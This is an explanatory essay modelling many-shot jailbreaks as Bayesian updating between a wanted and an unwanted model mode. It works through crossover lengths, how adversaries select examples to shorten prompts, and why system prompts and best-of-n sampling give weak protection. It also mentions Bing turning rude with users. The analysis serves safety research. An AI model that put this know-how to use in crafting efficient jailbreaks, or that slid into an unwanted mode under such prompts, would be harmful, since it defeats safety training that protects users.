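# How much adversarial context it takes to shift a language model into an unwanted mode

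## What it means for a prompt to change a model's mode

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies that offer one to the public train it to refuse harmful requests, but this training can fail. A model that refuses a request when it appears alone may answer the same request at the end of a long document in which an assistant answers dozens like it. If a developer knows how much text its model can process at once and exactly how it trained the model, can the developer predict how many such examples the model will withstand?

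A model's input limit and training recipe aren't enough to predict how many examples it takes to change its behaviour. The input limit only caps the number of examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model from 2026, lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so more than 9,000 examples of 100 tokens each would fit. Whether the behaviour changes after ten examples, after 5,000 or not at all depends on how probable the unwanted behaviour was at the start and how much each example raises that probability. A training recipe gives neither number directly. One line of theory treats the examples as evidence and tries to calculate how many are needed from those two numbers.

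### From next-word prediction to refusal

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce a reply, software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers fit the distribution to an enormous body of writing in a stage called pre-training. Given a recipe or a rant, the resulting "base model" will continue it as the same kind of text.

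The prompt is the text the model conditions on, and the context window is the most text it can handle at once, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", as distinct from the training corpus. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of 1 million tokens for a model released in September 2026. Instructions, earlier turns and documents all take up room in the window. Accuracy and recall get worse as it fills, so a very long prompt can disturb a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to what its examples show.

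A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is a large part of what makes the models useful. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a model from 2020, put the highest probability on "Polish", although the prompt didn't state that the task was nationalities. A prompt full of bad behaviour is also a set of examples, and a model can learn from it in the same way.

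A base model goes through post-training before it becomes a product. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), this usually includes further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training to follow a written specification of good conduct. These make the model good at predicting what one particular character, a helpful and harmless "Assistant", would write next. When someone asks that character for something harmful, the likely continuation is a refusal.

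The disagreement that matters for the developer's question is whether post-training removes the other reply or only makes it improbable. If some probability is left, then in principle a prompt can raise it. (A product may still block the answer further along. OpenAI lists automated checks on harmful responses as a protection separate from the model's own training. The developer's question is about the model alone.)

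### One model, several patterns of behaviour

Andreas illustrates the idea of a mode with a toy example. A committee with equal numbers of three kinds of author writes an encyclopedia. A-authors believe one set of propositions, B-authors believe another, and O-authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and no byline. To predict the next proposition well, a program has to work out from the article so far which kind of author is probably writing.

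Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% a B-author, and 36% only an O-author. A simple classifier that looked at the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type correctly 98% of the time. That is about as well as a perfect classifier could do from the text alone, if the two sets are equal in size and do not overlap, and each proposition is one token. Under those assumptions, an O-author looks like an A- or B-author after five propositions only if all five come from the same set, which has a chance of 1 in 16. O-authors write a third of the articles, so a perfect classifier would be wrong on 1 article in 48 and score 97.9%. The network's state therefore held about as much information on authorship as the text did. When Andreas set that state to the average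 for A-articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

The network has a set of modes, which are coherent patterns of behaviour, each with a weight that the text so far raises or lowers. The network as a whole has no beliefs about the toy world, and its output is contradictory from one article to the next. Much of the literature calls a mode a "persona". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and adds that a persona need not behave identically everywhere, because persona and situation together predict behaviour. One odd reply is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed mode.

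For safety two modes are enough. Write $P_-$ for the unwanted mode, $P_+$ for the wanted one, and $w$ for the share of the unwanted mode before any prompt:

$$P(\text{text}) = w\,P_-(\text{text}) + (1-w)\,P_+(\text{text})$$

A prompt changes the shares by Bayes' rule. Each mode's new share is its old share times the probability of the prompt under that mode, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. Text that is much more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ increases the share of $P_-$, and the model's next reply then comes mostly from $P_-$.

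Xie and colleagues had worked out this kind of updating for in-context learning a year before Andreas wrote, and *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian reading of it. In their setting the hidden variable is a "concept", for instance the pattern of a short biography, and every training document comes from one concept. They proved that as examples pile up in a prompt, the weight of every rival concept shrinks towards zero relative to the right one, on a condition. The information in each example that separates the concepts must exceed the noise that comes from stitching unrelated examples together. (Biographies do not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".)

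The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many examples and assumes a model that matches its training distribution exactly, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples a real prompt needs. In small synthetic experiments, two quite different network designs learned in context, as expected from the theory, and this learning depended on the training documents having hidden concepts.

### Units for evidence

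Probabilities are awkward for counting evidence because they bunch up near 0 and 1. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% and a move from 50% to 67% look nothing alike, yet in both the odds double, and the same piece of evidence would produce either. Log-odds remove the problem. They are the natural logarithm of the probability of the unwanted mode divided by the probability of the wanted one:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

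Measured in nats, the log-odds are −6.9 for a probability of 0.1% and 0 for even odds, and each doubling of the odds adds 0.69. Bayes' rule becomes addition on this scale, so each example adds its own amount to the running total.

This is also why steady accumulation can look like a sudden flip. When the log-odds rise from −7 to −3, the probability of the unwanted mode rises from 0.1% to about 5%, which a tester who samples a few dozen replies could easily miss. An equal increase in the log-odds, from −3 to 1, then raises the probability to 73%.

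Experimenters can calculate the negative log-likelihood of a particular answer, $-\ln p(\text{answer})$, for any model whose output probabilities are available, but they can't observe a mode's log-odds directly. An answer with a probability of 1% has a negative log-likelihood of 4.6 nats, and one with a probability of 50% has 0.69. The measure is useful because it can show a change in the probability of an unwanted answer long before that answer is common enough to appear in samples.

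The remaining quantity is how far apart two modes are. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is an average log ratio:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_-}\left[\ln \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}\right]$$

$D$ is the average, over text from the unwanted mode, of the log of the ratio between the text's probability under the unwanted mode and its probability under the wanted one. If the unwanted mode complies with a certain kind of request 90% of the time and the wanted mode 10% of the time, then $D = 0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$ nats per reply. A single refusal among the examples would still move the total 2.2 nats toward the wanted mode. The number of examples needed to change the mode depends on both $D$ and the starting log-odds.

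The divergence is not symmetric. In the encyclopedia, under the same assumptions as before, each proposition an A-author writes is twice as likely from an A-author as from an O-author, so the divergence of A from O is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The divergence of O from A is infinite, because an O-author sometimes writes B-propositions and an A-author never does, so the first B-proposition rules out an A-author.

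### Why a well-behaved model should contain its opposite

That asymmetry is central to the best-known informal version of the mixture picture. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) proposed that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to draw out the exact opposite. The name comes from Waluigi, the scheming counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo describes a model's output as a superposition of characters whose weights a prompt updates in a "roughly-bayesian way".

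Part of the argument is that it takes a lot of information to specify a polite, honest, careful character, but very little more to specify its opposite. Another part is that rules in the training text tend to appear near accounts of people breaking them. The third is that a bad character can pretend to be good, so polite lines fit both characters, but one openly hostile line rules out the good one. Nardo therefore conjectured that long conversations would end in the bad character and stay there, and cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became rude with some users in early 2023 and did not become polite again.

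Nardo's conjecture overreaches because it assumes that a good character can never lapse. Real text gives lapses a small probability, so one hostile line is strong but not conclusive evidence of a bad character, and later good behaviour can count against it. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply to Nardo, also disputes the premise about training. It argues that where a desirable property is simple and already common in the data, optimising for it should not make its opposite any easier to reach. Nardo also expected models to drift as conversations grow longer, but length alone does not seem to cause drift, and the content of the conversation seems to matter instead. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other bounded tasks keep models in the Assistant character, while emotionally charged conversations and demands that the model reflect on its own workings pull them out of it.

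Wolf and colleagues, citing both Andreas and Nardo, turned the informal picture into theorems about two-component mixtures. Their result bears on the developer's question because the prompt length that guarantees unwanted behaviour grows as $w$ shrinks, so a limit on prompt length could, in theory, act as a guardrail. They acknowledge that the mixture assumption is weak by itself, since any distribution can be split into a better-behaved part and a worse-behaved part by sorting its sources. The stronger assumption is that the two parts stay measurably distinct as the text goes on.

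Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, and that post-training updates this distribution using training episodes as evidence. The result is still a distribution, which the prompt conditions further. The paper describes a long run of compliant examples as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests".

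Models' internal activity provides some support for this. Lu and colleagues recorded it while three open models played 275 roles. The main direction of variation ran from ghosts and bards at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default Assistant close to the consultant end. The directions were nearly identical in the one model they could compare with its base version, so post-training seems to have selected a region of a space that already existed. They describe models as only loosely tethered to that region. Their measurements give positions along a direction rather than probabilities, so they do not provide a value for $w$.

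It is also not settled that models update as Bayes' rule requires. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Under this property, the learner's forecast for a later example must equal, on average, its forecast for the next one. The mixture is best treated as an approximation and judged by whether the counts it predicts are accurate.

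### Context, attempts and search

An adversary can get an unwanted answer by adding examples to the prompt, or in at least two other ways. These methods require different resources, and a model's resistance to one is a poor predictor of its resistance to the others.

The simplest way to get an unwanted reply without changing the model's mode is to try repeatedly. If an unwanted reply has one chance in a thousand, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, though the log-odds on any single attempt stay the same. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured this with many variants of the same request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the test requests when asked once, and to 78% within 10,000 attempts. The share rose with the number of attempts roughly as a power law. When a successful prompt was run again, it succeeded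 only about 20% of the time, so most of the successes came by chance from a model that still usually refused.

An adversary can also use an algorithm to search for a short string of characters that makes the model comply. Such an optimised string is often meaningless to a human reader. Marks and colleagues doubt that it is evidence of anything about the Assistant. They think it exploits something like a bug in the underlying network, which disrupts how the network portrays the character. Once a reply has begun compliantly, they say, ordinary inference takes over and the model continues in the same way. Counting examples is of little use for measuring this kind of attack, since the string can be very short. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of a certain length is enough when its text comes from the unwanted mode, but they do not prove that a shorter prompt would fail, so their theorems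 do not rule out such strings.

Adversaries can combine repeated attempts with examples in the prompt, and Hughes and colleagues found that they needed many fewer attempts when they did. But the developer is asking about context alone, and wants to know how many recognisable examples of the unwanted behaviour a single prompt must contain before the model produces that behaviour.

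## How evidence for a mode adds up

Suppose a prompt contains $N$ examples, $d_1$ to $d_N$, each a question with an answer. Dividing one mode's updated share by the other's cancels the rescaling in Bayes' rule and leaves the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the prompt's probabilities under the two modes. Each of those probabilities is a product, with one factor for every example given the examples before it, so taking logarithms gives a sum:

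$$L_N = \ln\frac{w}{1-w} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{P_-(d_i \mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})}{P_+(d_i \mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})}$$

Here $L_N$ is the log-odds of the unwanted mode after $N$ examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for models that read images as well as text.

The first term describes the model before it sees any examples. It is negative when the unwanted mode has less than half the weight, and the starting gap is how far below zero it is. For small $w$, the gap is almost exactly $\ln(1/w)$, which is 13.8 nats when $w$ is one in a million. Each of the other terms is the evidence from one example, which is positive if the unwanted mode was more likely than the wanted mode to produce that example and negative if it was less likely.

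If the examples are independent samples from the unwanted mode, the average of each term is the divergence $D$, by definition. The log-odds then rise by $D$ per example on average and reach zero at the crossover length:

$$N^* \approx \frac{\ln(1/w)}{D}$$

Wolf and colleagues' theorems give a guaranteed prompt length of the same general form. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) gives the multiplicative version for a prompt drawn from one component of a mixture. The ratio of the prompt's probability under any other component to its probability under the correct one shrinks exponentially in the number of examples times the smallest divergence between components.

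In the formula, making the unwanted mode a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats to the gap, whatever $w$ was before, but halving $D$ doubles the length.

The formula for $N^*$ treats examples as independent. If an adversary pastes the same example ten times, both modes can predict the tenth copy from the first nine, so that copy's term in the exact sum is close to zero, but the formula would count it at full value.

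### A worked example

Suppose a model's unwanted mode gives a telltale answer with probability 0.9 and its wanted mode gives it with probability 0.1. Suppose also that both modes are equally likely to face the same questions, so the questions carry no evidence, and that $w$ is one in a million. Each telltale answer in the prompt then adds 2.20 nats, any other answer subtracts the same amount, and $D$ is 1.76 nats, as before. Dividing 13.8 by 1.76 gives 7.9, so $N^*$ is about 8.

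If the modes are closer together, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a telltale answer adds only 0.85 nats, and three answers in ten are evidence for the other mode. $D$ falls to 0.34 and $N^*$ rises to about 41.

Predicting the answers a user would see requires converting the log-odds back to probabilities. Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of a harmful output is the average of the two modes' rates, weighted by the modes' current shares. In the 0.9 and 0.1 case, the model gives the telltale answer 10% of the time before any examples, 50% of the time at the crossover, and at most 90% of the time.

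Counting bad replies is a poor way to measure $w$. Practically all of the bad replies in the 10% figure are lapses by the wanted mode, and the rate would still be 10% if the unwanted mode did not exist. Two models could therefore look identical in an ordinary test even if one has a crossover length of eight and the other never crosses over.

$D$ also sets how abrupt the change looks. Raising the unwanted mode's share from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 nats of evidence, which is between two and three average examples when $D$ is 1.76 and 13 when $D$ is 0.34. On a plot of bad answers against prompt length, the first change would look like a sudden flip and the second like a drift, although the mechanism is the same.

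### The same sum in statistics

Alan Turing used this arithmetic for codebreaking in 1940 and 1941. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Turing added up logarithms of likelihood ratios to discriminate between hypotheses, and named the units. A "natural ban" is now called a nat. A "ban" is the base-10 equivalent, named after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the sheets the codebreakers used to record their totals. A prior of one in a million is a gap of six bans. Good, in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, adds that Turing saw how to estimate in advance how many trials it would take to reach a threshold, which is the calculation of $N^*$.

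Abraham Wald invented the method independently and took the theory much further. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test for deciding which of two distributions a series of items comes from, inspecting them one at a time. The tester keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios and stops when it passes an upper or a lower threshold. The total is a random walk whose average step, called the drift, is $D$ when the items come from the first distribution. For a language model, the starting gap takes the place of the upper threshold.

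Wald's theory also describes how much individual prompts vary, which the formula for $N^*$ leaves out. *Topics in the Design of Experiments* (Coad, 2020) derives the average length of a test from Wald's equation, in which the average total at the stopping point equals the average step times the average number of steps. In the 0.9 and 0.1 case, the total moves in steps of 2.20 nats, so it first passes 13.8 at 15.4 nats, when telltale answers outnumber the others by seven. Wald's equation then gives an average of 8.75 examples, slightly more than $N^*$. About 48% of sampled prompts cross at the seventh example, and 92% have crossed by the eleventh.

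The crossing point is much less predictable when the modes are close. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average first crossing comes after 42.5 examples, with a standard deviation of about 15. Turing found that if the evidence from one observation follows a normal distribution, its variance in nats is twice its mean. The 0.7 and 0.3 case nearly fits this rule, with a variance of 0.60 against a doubled mean of 0.68. When $D$ is small, the typical step is therefore much larger than the drift. Good calls the variance "disconcertingly large" in radar and in codebreaking. If a model has two close modes, an experimenter learns very little about $N^*$ by noting where the behaviour changes in a single long prompt.

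In a sense, $N^*$ is also a limit on any reader. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests with the same error rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average. A monitor that reads the prompt with an exact description of both modes, and is allowed a false alarm on one wanted-mode prompt in a million, would also need about eight sampled examples in the first case, because its threshold is the same 13.8 nats.

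The analogy with Wald's test has limits. The test stops at a threshold, but a language model produces text from a blend of the modes at every point, including well before the crossover, and later examples can bring the log-odds back below zero. Even odds are a convenient reference point on a smooth curve. The adversary decides when to stop adding examples and can put the real request wherever the log-odds are highest.

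More seriously, Wald's guarantees assume that the evidence is sampled at random. Coad shows that if the items come from the second distribution, the likelihood ratio has at most a $1/B$ chance of ending the test at an upper threshold of $B$ or more. For the model, text sampled from the wanted mode therefore has at most about a one in a million chance of ever bringing the odds to even. In the 0.9 and 0.1 case, the exact chance is one in 4.8 million, however long the text. This suggests that ordinary use will almost never flip this model by accident, but the bound doesn't apply to text an adversary writes, because the adversary doesn't sample from the wanted mode.

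### When the adversary picks every example

The formula for $N^*$ assumes that the adversary samples text from the unwanted mode and uses all of it. In the first case, a tenth of that text is answers that the wanted mode would have given, and each of them reduces the evidence for the unwanted mode by 2.20 nats. An adversary who leaves these out and includes only telltale answers gains 2.20 nats from each one and closes the gap in 7 examples. In the second case, the same selection gains 0.85 nats from each answer and closes the gap in 17.

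So cutting $D$ by a factor of five, from 1.76 to 0.34, lengthens a sampled prompt from 8 examples to 41 but a selected prompt only from 7 to 17, about two and a half times. The reason is easy to see in the algebra. When the two modes have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ for the telltale answer, the divergence is

$$D = (2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logarithm is the evidence from one telltale answer. The factor $2p-1$ reduces that evidence to account for the other answers, and it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 between the two cases. Half of the apparent gain in safety comes from these other answers in the sampled text, which an adversary can delete.

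For a selected prompt the relevant quantity is the largest log-likelihood ratio that any one example can have:

$$D_\infty = \ln \max_s \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) treats the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the largest log ratio, $D_\infty$, as Rényi divergences of order 1 and order infinity. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the largest log ratio is never below the average. Both measures add up over independent examples. If no example can add more than $D_\infty$, a prompt needs at least as many examples as the starting gap divided by $D_\infty$ to bring the odds to even. This is the sort of lower bound the developer needs, since $N^*$ is only the typical number of examples required by a particular way of writing prompts.

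With two possible answers, the floor is not far below $N^*$. Real examples are whole passages with many possible wordings, and for these the average evidence per example can be far below the maximum. Suppose a phrase appears in one in a thousand examples from the unwanted mode and one in a billion from the wanted mode. It contributes only 0.014 nats to $D$, too little to notice in a measurement, but a single occurrence adds 13.8 nats, enough to close the whole gap. Whether real models have such phrases is an empirical question. A measured value of $D$ can't rule them out, and a floor based on $D_\infty$ would require a search over all possible text.

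Most adversaries lie somewhere between sampling and perfect selection. They write examples by hand, or have another program write them, and the result matches neither mode. Xie and colleagues use an identity that covers this. Write $D(A\|B)$ for the divergence of $A$ from $B$, so that the $D$ used so far is $D(P_-\|P_+)$. If the prompt's text comes from some other source $Q$, the average evidence per example is a difference of two divergences:

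$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{P_-(d)}{P_+(d)}\right] = D(Q\|P_+) - D(Q\|P_-)$$

The text moves the model towards whichever mode it resembles more, and the greater the difference in resemblance, the faster the model moves. For an adversary who always writes the telltale answer in the first case, the text's divergences from the wanted and unwanted modes are 2.30 and 0.11, and the difference is the 2.20 nats found above. If only half of the written answers were telltale, the two divergences would be equal and the prompt would not move the model towards either mode, however long it was. Strange text is therefore weak evidence if it is about equally strange under both modes. For a given distance from the wanted mode, an adversary does best by imitating the unwanted one closely.

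### The way back

After a prompt has shifted a model, ordinary text can move it back. Each example from the wanted mode lowers the log-odds of the unwanted mode by $D(P_+\|P_-)$ on average, the divergence in the reverse direction. In both worked cases the two divergences are equal, because one mode is as likely to give the telltale answer as the other is to avoid it. In the first case, eight examples sampled from the unwanted mode bring the model to even odds, and about eight ordinary examples return it to where it began.

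That symmetry depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose the unwanted mode misbehaves in half of its replies and the wanted mode in one of a hundred. A bad reply is then 50 times as likely under the unwanted mode and adds 3.91 nats. A good reply is only about twice as likely under the wanted mode and subtracts 0.68 nats, so it takes almost six good replies to cancel a bad one. On average, an example from the unwanted mode adds 1.61 nats and one from the wanted mode subtracts 0.64. With the same starting gap as before, the model reaches even odds after about 9 examples from the unwanted mode, and it then takes about 22 from the wanted mode to return to the starting odds.

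Good lists a rule, noticed in 1948, that when each observation has two possible outcomes, observations from the more consistent source carry less evidence on average. A safety-trained model is meant to be very consistent in its wanted mode, while its unwanted mode may be erratic, staying polite and helpful much of the time. Ordinary text therefore restores the wanted mode slowly, because the unwanted mode could easily have produced it too.

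Making the wanted mode stricter doesn't help with this. If that mode lapsed once in 10,000 replies instead of once in a hundred, one bad example would add 8.5 nats. A good example would subtract at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, even if the wanted mode never lapsed. A stricter wanted mode produces fewer bad replies in normal use, but at a fixed $w$ it also makes each bad example stronger evidence for the unwanted mode.

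The two rates also determine how a prompt that mixes harmful and benign examples affects the model. In Zhang and colleagues' version, if a fraction $r$ of the examples are harmful, the log-odds of the unwanted mode change on average by $r\alpha - (1-r)\beta$ per example, where $\alpha$ is the evidence from a harmful example and $\beta$ the counter-evidence from a benign one. For sampled examples, with $\alpha = 1.61$ and $\beta = 0.64$, the break-even fraction is 28%. A prompt in which a third of the examples are harmful would therefore shift the model toward the unwanted mode, even though most of the examples are benign.

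Gradual evidence of this kind also undercuts Nardo's conjecture that long conversations end in the bad character. A reader of *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* answered it with a toy case. Suppose the good character always writes "A", the bad one writes "A" or "B" with equal chance, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each "A" doubles the odds that the good character is writing. The chance that a "B" ever appears is 50%, the same as the chance that the bad character was writing from the start. Each polite reply is slight evidence against the bad character, and this evidence accumulates over a long conversation. Nardo agreed that a shift to the bad character is not inevitable.

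Another reader objected that a model can't use anything outside its context window, so evidence for the good character can't accumulate forever and a "B" must come eventually. That is correct, but the wait would be very long. If the toy program used only the last 100 letters and all of them were "A", the chance that the next letter would be "B" is about one in $10^{30}$.

### Whether models add correctly

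The derivation is exact for an ideal Bayesian reader with two modes. Language models are something else, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal states of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, while it answered under different sets of examples, then fitted statistical mixtures with one to four clusters to those states. Two clusters gave the best balance of fit and simplicity by a standard criterion. This is encouraging evidence for two modes, but it is weak because the experimenters supplied the different kinds of prompt, so the clusters may partly reflect differences in the prompts rather than in how the model was disposed to act.

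Evidence is mixed on whether language models update their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this by giving models a series of observations in guessing games and in an invented world of proteins. Models that answered directly generally violated the rule. Reasoning models could compute the right probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With access to code, they could also approximate the probabilities in cases that have no exact solution. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models that had only been pre-trained and found that larger and more capable ones came closer to the rule.

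Neither result applies straightforwardly to modes. These experiments concern the probabilities a model assigns to hypotheses it is given, and nobody asks a model what share of the mixture its unwanted mode has. A model could be poor at stating probabilities about proteins and still predict text much as a mixture would, since its developers trained it to predict text.

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) uses a counting task that is a closer analogue. Seven models saw letters one per turn, typically 40 of them, and had to report which of two target letters had appeared more often. The correct method adds one for the first target, subtracts one for the second, and checks the sign of the total. This total follows the same random walk as the worked example, in different units. When the models answered directly, they did about as well as guessing. Their answers depended heavily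 on the last few letters, slightly on the first, and hardly at all on the middle. When they reasoned before answering, they weighted the letters nearly equally.

If examples of bad behaviour work in the same way, a direct answer depends on their position in the prompt as well as their number, and the sum overstates the effect of those in the middle. It is very uncertain whether they do. The writer's character is far more useful than letter counts for predicting ordinary text, so a model may track it much better.

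It helps to separate what the examples contain from what the model does with them. $D$ is a property of the two modes. The evidence rate is the average rise in log-odds that one example actually causes in a given model, and $N^*$ for that model is the starting gap divided by the evidence rate. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, build the distinction into their equation. They apply Bayes' rule to a run of identical examples, then multiply the number of examples by a fitted constant $K$, the efficiency with which the model uses them. In the notation used here:

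$$L_N = \ln\frac{w}{1-w} + K N \ln\frac{P_-(d)}{P_+(d)}$$

Arora and colleagues tested their law on small models that they had trained on text from five artificial sources in equal proportions. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching those proportions, and longer examples gave a larger $K$. They also fitted each law to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law's normalised error on the predicted points was 0.049, against 0.062 for a power law, the best of the three alternatives. But when they fitted the laws to all the data, the four were almost indistinguishable. A good fit to a complete curve is therefore poor evidence that a model is adding up log-likelihood ratios, and prediction beyond the fitted range is a better test.

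A constant $K$ rescales $N^*$ but doesn't otherwise change the argument. The evidence rate may instead fall as the prompt grows, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes in its model of sublinear growth. In that case, a developer who calculates the crossover length from the rate on the first few examples will underestimate it.

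## Proved bounds on prompt length, and their terms measured in one model family

The sum of log-likelihood ratios gives a typical crossover length if $w$ and $D$ are known. Wolf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt of a known length is always enough to bring out an unwanted mode. They then tried to measure the terms of their formula in Llama 2, a model family Meta released in 2023.

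### What the theorems assume

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score after a prompt $s$, written $B(s)$, is the average score of the sentence it would write next. Suppose the unwanted mode scores at most $\gamma$, a negative number. They aim to prove that, for any small margin $\epsilon$, some prompt brings the whole model's score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. They measure prompt length in sentences.

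The model is the same two-mode mixture as before. Its weights apply to whole texts, so each text comes entirely from one mode, and the evidence changes only the odds on which mode that is.

The modes must meet two conditions. First, each new sentence from the unwanted mode must carry, on average, more than $\beta$ nats of evidence that this mode wrote it, however many sentences it has already written. This makes $\beta$ a lower bound on the divergence per sentence. Second, the unwanted mode's average score must be $\gamma$ or lower after every possible prompt, even one made up entirely of good behaviour.

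Some of the results also require a limit on noise, which Wolf and colleagues call $\sigma$-similarity. Two modes are $\sigma$-similar if the variance of the log-likelihood ratio over $n$ sentences is always below $n\sigma^2$.

### The main theorem

The proof uses $n$ sentences sampled from the unwanted mode. Their total log-likelihood ratio averages more than $\beta n$, so at least one text of $n$ sentences has a ratio above $\beta n$ and can serve as the prompt.

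After this prompt, the model's score is the average of the two modes' scores, weighted by their current shares. The two scores differ by at most 2, so the model's score is within twice the wanted mode's remaining share of the unwanted mode's score. A share is never larger than the corresponding odds, which gives

$$|B(s) - B_-(s)| \;\le\; 2\,\frac{1-w}{w}\,\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)} \;<\; \frac{2}{w}\,e^{-\beta n}$$

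where $B_-(s)$ is the unwanted mode's score after the same prompt. It remains to choose $n$ large enough to bring the right-hand side below $\epsilon$. With Wolf and colleagues' constants, the length is

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

(The argument would also work with $\ln 2$ in place of $\ln 4$.)

The first term is the crossover length again, with $\beta$ in place of $D$. The other two terms account for the extra length needed to go past even odds until the wanted mode has almost no share left. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, they add up to 3.7 nats. For a $w$ of one in a million and a $\beta$ of 1.76, the guaranteed length is about 10 and the crossover length is about 8.

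This theorem shows only that such a prompt exists. A companion result shows that a prompt sampled at random from the unwanted mode works with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it is longer than both twice the length above and $4\sigma^2/(\beta^2\delta)$ sentences. The second condition is there because a short sample may by chance carry much less evidence than average.

### System prompts, conversations and choosing among answers

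Developers often place fixed instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's text. If these instructions read like $|s_0|$ sentences from the wanted mode, they lower the log-odds before the adversary has written anything. Wolf and colleagues prove that the adversary can make up the difference with an additional

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,|s_0| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}} + 1$$

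sentences, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\beta'$ is a ceiling on the average evidence that a sentence from the wanted mode carries in that mode's favour. The square-root term allows for a system prompt that carries more than average, and the 1 is a badly behaved sentence that the proof inserts to draw the two modes apart. For long system prompts the linear term dominates, so doubling the instructions roughly doubles the extra text in the guarantee. No finite system prompt makes the model safe under these assumptions.

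In a conversation, the model's early replies probably come from the wanted mode. Like the system prompt, each refusal then stays in the context as evidence for that mode, so the guaranteed length grows with every reply. By this bound, an adversary needs more text if it is spread over many turns than if it is all in one prompt. However, the proof assumes that the wanted mode writes every reply. Once the log-odds pass zero, most replies come from the unwanted mode and help the adversary, so a real conversation could flip sooner.

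The remaining extension covers a defender who draws $n$ answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one. A bad answer reaches the user only if all $n$ come from the unwanted mode. The wanted mode's share must therefore be about $n$ times smaller than before, which adds $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences to the prompt. With a $\beta$ of 20, drawing a thousand answers would make the adversary add about a third of a sentence.

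The $(\ln n)/\beta$ correction makes the defence look almost worthless because the proof treats the best of $n$ answers from the unwanted mode as no better than a typical one. Suppose the unwanted mode misbehaves in 90% of its replies, independently each time. Then 20 replies have an 88% chance of including at least one good one, which the defender would pick even if the log-odds were far above zero. The correction is right only for a mode whose answers are all about equally bad.

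### A sufficient length is not a required length

All of these lengths are sufficient, but Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that shorter prompts may work. For example, the theorem could give a length of 50 sentences for a model that one well-chosen sentence would shift.

Wolf and colleagues prove an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt that works. The bound has $\beta$ in its denominator, so it falls as $\beta$ rises, but the shortest prompt could stay the same length or get longer even as the bound falls. The proof therefore doesn't establish their suggestion that a behaviour with a lower prior weight might still need a shorter prompt if it is more distinguishable.

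For example, suppose that in the earlier case with close modes (0.7 and 0.3), the unwanted mode also uses a certain phrase very rarely, but a million times more often than the wanted mode does. The case with distant modes (0.9 and 0.1) still has about five times the divergence, and sampled text still flips the model much sooner in that case. But an adversary who picks the examples needs seven of them when the modes are distant and only one when they are close.

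The theory's prediction that the crossover length falls as the divergence $D$ rises applies only to sampled prompts. A test of it therefore has to vary $D$ while keeping the method of writing prompts fixed.

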